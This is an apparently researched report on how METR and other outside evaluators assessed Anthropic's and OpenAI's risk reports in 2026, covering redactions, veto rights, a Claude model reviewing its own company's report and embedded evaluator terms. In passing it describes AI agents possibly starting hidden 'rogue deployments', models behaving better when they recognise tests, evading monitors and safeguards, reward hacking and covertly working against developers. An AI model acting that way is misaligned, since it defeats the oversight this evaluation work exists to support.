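The public report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and the fifth to "public safety reasons". METR largely accepted these reasons, but it said one of the first four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth. METR judged that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage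 with little harm.

But the four tests cover only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. In private correspondence, Anthropic had also given METR information that did not appear in the report at all, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included it.

### Judgments that changed after private correspondence

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. The table shows where the answers affected its judgment.

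| Subject | What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power | More results from its automated scans of the tasks; one scan had failed on 4% of them, but staff had done a basic check of those | Reduced a significant issue to a minor one |
| Why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models | The cause of the change | Removed a minor issue |
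| Whether the model reasons openly about cheating | It generally did so in the test concerned | Removed a minor issue |
| How well the model completes suspicious side tasks unnoticed | The experiments had flaws, and its true performance was probably lower than reported | Slightly less worry about this ability, slightly more about errors in other experiments |
| How similar Opus 4.6 was to Opus 4.5 | Details of the changes in scale and training | Doubt that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was strong evidence about Opus 4.6 |

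The first three answers reassured METR, but the last worried it. Someone with only the public report could not have made these adjustments, and might have been too worried about one claim and too trusting of another.

Anthropic's confidentiality check led to only one change in METR's text, which also concerned the similarity between the two models. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the changes in scale and training, and stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. But Anthropic had used the similarity as a reason to expect Opus 4.6 to be safe, so readers lost some detail on a point where METR disagreed with the company.

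METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections were that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and that the report offered little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR's verdict also relied partly on publicly available evidence, since it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

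Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then wrote a second review that dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both reviews and recommended the first, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it on 11 February. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic would have claimed without an outside reviewer.

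Under the nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact METR's review and, because the process was still a pilot, could also veto its publication. METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence from a favourable review, because a harsher one might never have been published. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR tell people from the start that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked why if no review had appeared.

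### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

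Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

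Of the five employees who initially gave other answers, three thought the model would probably reach that level and two thought it already could. Anthropic messaged all five directly about their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that employees might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in conversation, especially because Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. After reading private summaries of the exchanges, METR had no reason to think there had been strong pressure.

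But the correspondence also showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this significant because Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. After the follow-up, fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and the sixteenth had given no direct answer. Anthropic's public system card disclosed the five initial answers, so a careful reader could have questioned the follow-up, but only someone able to question Anthropic would have learned about the missing response.

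METR also read the survey itself, which the public could not see. Employees could see from the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate the model's abilities.

Some of METR's objections didn't depend on private information. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR objected that progress could still become dangerously fast if models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

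METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's original evidence. The review is therefore a less reassuring precedent for internal-only models such as Model 2, which have no record of public use for a reviewer to consider.

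The four redaction tests would not have revealed any of these problems. Anthropic redacted one whole appendix of the February report, but it did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. The automated research section relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic had summarised or left out, and METR did not review whether those omissions were appropriate.

METR's review was also limited to one type of risk and did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later corrected its February assessment because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors' conversations ran without biological weapons filters. The Next Web reported that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from very low. A reviewer reading that part of the report would probably have missed the problem too, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms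 when writing it.

### Public and private wording in August 2026

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

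The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty. With a central estimate just below two, the chance that the true figure was above two might be slightly under 50%, or lower if Anthropic was right that the estimate was too high. Someone who read "not yet" would probably assume a much smaller chance. Commercial secrecy doesn't obviously explain the omission, because competitors could already learn from the public version that the figure was below two.

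METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, the point at which the company had promised to take more care. Anthropic could therefore be right about the low risk but too confident that its models had not reached the threshold.

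Anthropic did say publicly that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because, as Axios reported, its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. But readers could not tell from this how close the estimated speed-up was to two. They had only the firmer wording from 14 August until METR published its review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks later.

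METR's terms also changed. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the misalignment section of the same report, had agreed to the task before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and Anthropic could still veto their review. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR wrote that review alongside a larger study with deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

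### A review by a Claude model

For the August report, Anthropic also used one of its own models as a reviewer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. The review first noted the conflict of interest in a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then described the section as candid and largely faithful.

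The review also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The first was that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that a system the argument relied on to keep certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and some test material had leaked into the training data. The third concerned an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full. Claude rated it among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account.

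Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating, which METR could hardly have learned from the report alone.

This kind of review can look for omissions, which METR's redaction tests do not cover. A model can search far more internal messages and code in 24 minutes than a person could, and the company does not have to show its secrets to outsiders. In this case, the search also gave the public reason to think that the redaction was material, though readers still don't know what happened in the redacted incident.

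However, the review was not independent. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, wrote its instructions, controlled its access and decided whether to publish the review. Mythos 5 was also one of the models being assessed. If it had the kind of hidden misalignment that the report described as very unlikely, nobody could trust its review on that question. An honest model can also fail to recognize the significance of what it reads, as the agent in AuditBench often did. The review's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its praise, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to want them and conceded that they were fair.

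The public has little else to go on for much of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was moderately reassured by how many failures Anthropic had disclosed, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst ones. But thezvi found several claims hard to evaluate from outside, especially those about whether Anthropic's training could have produced hidden misalignment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of these reports but had not done so, and thezvi thought it should at least request one next time.

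### METR's own assessment of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR built its own argument instead of starting from the company's, as it did in its reviews for Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the chain of thought, and to non-public information such as how staff used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the assessment covered a company's overall risk at a given time, whereas most assessments covered a single model at its public release. METR could therefore examine models that the companies might never release.

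METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not hide a large one from an active company investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

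METR drew on several sources rather than a single document from each company. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, and combined public reports of misbehaviour with incidents that companies had disclosed privately. One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its agents. METR said this range of evidence let it put limits on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR had complained that Anthropic's evidence did not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

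According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of the announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence to make public. Anthropic's veto over METR's reviews, by contrast, covered the whole text.

A company that controls which evidence is published can still mislead readers, even if the evaluator's conclusions are sound. Suppose an evaluator bases its conclusion on six reassuring facts and four worrying ones, and the company lets it publish all six reassuring facts but only two of the worrying ones. Readers should then trust the evaluator's conclusion more than their own impression of the published evidence, even though evidence is published so that they can check that conclusion.

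METR still relied on the companies' word for some important facts. It argued that monitoring would work partly because models needed to reason in words to solve hard problems, so their chain of thought would reveal what they were doing. It supported this with information about the models' design, its own experiments, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements did not rule out accidental training pressure. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic discovered that its first answer about such pressure might be wrong, but only after METR asked for details.

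## METR's assessment inside Anthropic, August to November 2026

METR's earlier reviews for Anthropic started from documents the company wrote. On 12 August 2026, a METR team instead began using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team finished on 29 October and published its assessment a week later. In the meantime, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators a lasting place inside the company, and six AI companies signed a White House accord that called for outside audits.

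### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wanted every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei considered this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. On 12 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was itself granting this access.

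Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge and answers its title's question with a flat no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, so this last objection holds however honest METR's staff are.

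On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
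- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these

The accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Its terms are also weaker than Amodei's pledge. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no requirement to publish anything, so the public could learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

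The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

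### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic described the arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic could not veto what they published. But Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

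The main weakness of METR's earlier reviews was that Anthropic could veto their publication. Anthropic can now redact parts of a report, but it can't stop METR from publishing the rest.

Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Its alternative was to let evaluators see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

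By Anthropic's own standard, independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Operational independence is harder to achieve because METR needs a company's permission to do this kind of research. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

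### The question and the evidence METR saw

METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could enter a loop called recursive self-improvement, in which each generation takes less time to develop than the last. Safety staff, evaluators and governments would then have less and less time to examine each new model. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of this kind.

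The team's effort amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of what Anthropic offered:

- measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from a mass of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scored attempts at tasks
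- the computing power used in each area of training
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
- forecasts of a future model's results
- interviews with relevant staff, about fifteen in all

This was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Readers know about the cancelled check only because METR mentioned it, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified how the computing power was divided.

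METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, Brinsa reports, and worked from records and interviews instead. This was a reasonable use of limited time, since METR would have learned little about the pace of progress over two and a half years from using a model for a few weeks. But METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models and did not rerun the tests to confirm them.

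METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This put internal and public models on one timeline, which public launch dates alone could not do.

### The benchmark trend

The main published evidence comes from AECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

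| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

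The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. The harder the unsolved tasks are assumed to be compared with the solved ones, the larger the advance implied by solving a few more of them. Varying this assumption produced the range from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

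The ratio also depends on the baseline. If the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since, the ratio is 1.9. But Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If 13 points a year would have been more typical, the same recent gains give a ratio of about 1.5. METR said the figure it got with all developers' models may have been lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

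The unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. With only the public models, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off advance and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models made that explanation less plausible. So the part of the trend that best supported a lasting acceleration came from models that no outsider had tested for this assessment.

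### From the trend to a judgment

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This conclusion covers only the kind of work that benchmarks measure, which has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. A model could improve quickly at such work and much more slowly at deciding which experiment is worth running.

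METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. It called its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 a guess. It thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration.

Uncertainty about the pace of progress also affects any estimate of AI's contribution. If Anthropic is progressing at twice the old rate, it gains an extra year of progress at that old rate every year, and if AI accounts for 80% of the gain, it contributes 0.8 of a year. With the same 80% share, AI contributes only 0.24 of a year if the true rate is 1.3 times the old one, and 1.6 years if it is three times. The estimate therefore varies almost sevenfold even if the 80% share is correct.

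Staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company's progress could have sped up much less. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI does 12 times faster and the other half to waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. AI can also lead people to do more work instead of finishing sooner. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

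METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's cautious verdict on the early warning threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That makes the conclusion somewhat more credible, since the team wasn't trying to confirm a view it already held.

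### Published conclusions and redacted evidence

As in METR's companion review of the August report, Anthropic could redact non-public information and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. "Majority" here refers to the evidence's importance, not its length.

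METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of withheld evidence, which appear below beside what METR published on related subjects.

| Evidence METR saw but could not describe | What METR published on the subject |
|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | The AECI trend, but no acceleration figures for individual stages of training |
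| Estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods, not more computing power) | The finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Details of possible bottlenecks | The general conclusion that METR had found none strong enough to stop further acceleration |
| Details of forecasts | Remarks about early signs of autonomous research, but no forecasts for future models |

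METR said that this table and notes elsewhere in the assessment covered every redaction important to its conclusions. A reader can therefore identify most of the gaps, although METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

Anthropic did not alter the main conclusions, so readers can take them as METR's real opinion, but they can't adjust that opinion in light of new findings. If one of the benchmarks turned out to be faulty, outsiders could recalculate the AECI trend without it. They couldn't tell how far METR's overall judgment should change, because they don't know how much it depended on AECI and how much on the hidden evidence.

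The loss is greatest for the conclusion that no bottleneck is likely to slow progress, which is also the conclusion that matters most for what happens next. Supporting it requires a list of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power or good research ideas, and a reason for dismissing each one. A critic would want to check that list for omissions, but readers have only the conclusion and not the list.

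Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but more informative evidence could also rule out extreme values at both ends without raising the estimate. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. METR's overall estimate of about 2 is very close to the 1.9 from the published trend, which suggests that the hidden evidence did not change the central figure much. It probably mattered more for judging the causes and future course of the acceleration, on which METR published few numbers.

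### Anthropic's reply and the request from Parliament

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its safety policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reported by the Associated Press and cited by Brinsa, he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

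This argument is stronger here than for most trade secrets, because if rapid progress is itself the danger, publishing a guide to it could increase the risk METR was trying to measure. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the argument doesn't apply equally to everything on METR's list. A description of a more efficient training method could clearly help a rival, while a broad range for the gains from better methods, with no explanation of how Anthropic achieved them, would help much less.

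METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". In its earlier reviews, METR had largely accepted Anthropic's reasons for redacting passages.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on 27 November to explain the redactions and provide the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called the difficulty of verifying METR's work a "trade-off" that the company continued to assess.

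Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason concerns what competitors might learn, so it would need another reason, such as a risk of leaks, to refuse this second request. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but thinks the US Congress should see the full report and should subpoena Anthropic if necessary.

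White's letter also mentioned Amodei's proposal for a legal "speed limit on recursive self-improvement". To enforce such a limit, a regulator would have to measure how fast a company's research is going and how much of that speed comes from AI. Those measurements would require much the same kinds of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

Anthropic agrees with METR, which provides some corroboration because Anthropic's staff have seen the hidden evidence. It is hard to say which way the company's interests would bias it. Faster research could bring tighter rules and oblige Anthropic to take more precautions, but it could also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

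### What a second team could check

A second team with no special access could repeat part of the benchmark analysis. It could run public tests on Anthropic's released models, choose its own assumptions about difficulty and see whether it got a similar range. Mowshowitz reproduces a chart that includes scores for internal models, so the team could also fit the trend with and without those scores. It couldn't confirm them, and METR didn't confirm them either. An evaluator with access to the unreleased models could check the scores by running a sample of the same tests. This would take little work and would strengthen the most important part of the trend.

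Ruling out computing power as the cause requires Anthropic's training records. A second team could check this without publishing the records if Anthropic let it see them and report only whether it agreed. The same arrangement would work for the estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks. Two teams working separately would give readers better evidence than one, even if Anthropic redacted the same passages from both reports.

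The interviews would be harder to repeat, since staff opinions may change as the models do, and employees who have read METR's conclusions may answer differently. The estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration might also change if the assessment were repeated. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the figure, even though they had far more of the evidence.

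## The terms of OpenAI's outside assessments, November 2026

In September 2026, AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, but they had not settled what the evaluators could see or publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to its systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The agreements provide much less access than Altman pledged, but they let outsiders see some of OpenAI's training and monitoring records.

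### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared six days after Altman's pledge. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
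2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its own staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact text only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
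4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and can count on their funding even if their conclusions are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the chief executive of Transluce, and a member of METR's policy staff, who signed in a personal capacity. Transluce and METR were both soon to work inside OpenAI, so the letter is partly a negotiating position. Most of its conditions would also help readers decide how far to trust an evaluation.

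The letter cites the forum's standard, AEF-1, as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could adopt more widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early application of the standard, so an evaluation can evidently follow AEF-1 while the companies still decide which non-public evidence appears in the report. The standard also gives evaluators a common way to report their working conditions, and Transluce plans to use it for that purpose at OpenAI.

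### The dispute over publication

OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. Each claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. If OpenAI keeps to these definitions, they would partly answer Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make claims an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

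OpenAI asks several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases. Some would judge whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deceiving people or evading restrictions. Others would have grey-box access to OpenAI's safeguards and test whether they withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them). OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how AI agents interact with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions.

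Companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. The delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company's argument is weak, since publishing the finding would not help an attacker.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take what they learned to rivals. Yet Amodei had publicly said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

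OpenAI's and Anthropic's demands may have changed within days. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before already chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and that reviewers could say when it had made large cuts.

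To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the embedded teams. This could stop an evaluator from copying a training method, but few employees would criticise their employer's safety practices in front of a colleague assigned to watch. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations rather than just individuals, it would make studies like METR's assessment of four companies much harder. There are also few qualified evaluators to divide among the companies.

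Someone with experience of earlier dealings also told Reuters that the information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. METR had run into the same overlap in its assessment at Anthropic.

### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of what OpenAI said about the assessors' work. The table combines OpenAI's statements with the assessors' own descriptions.

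| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions from during training, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Samples of model versions, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run |
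| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests, many earlier transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | The internals of models, which it analyses with its own software |

METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within the chosen run. This freedom could be very useful, because the break-in that Anthropic's first search missed was in records of the same general kind. METR and OpenAI also reached a preliminary agreement on a second project to test OpenAI's monitors.

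Apollo's assignment is broader. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo had a reason to look at training because earlier joint research had found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever graded them over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders.

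Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that hopes to be bought or to win more work has a reason not to embarrass its client, but Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

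Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also lets OpenAI influence who assesses it.

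Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI took two weeks to approve a request, a third of the six-week pilot would pass in the meantime. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly if that doesn't resolve the problem.

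OpenAI's general protocols for the four assessors include cool-off periods and responsible disclosure periods. A cool-off period usually restricts where people can work for a while after a sensitive assignment, so it could make leaks less likely without anyone having to monitor the evaluators. Responsible disclosure gives a company time to fix a problem before others publish it.

### Limits on what assessors can publish

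OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The last phrase is much broader than the letter's list of permitted reasons. Embedded evaluators go inside a company to see non-public information, so OpenAI could ask to redact almost anything they learn there.

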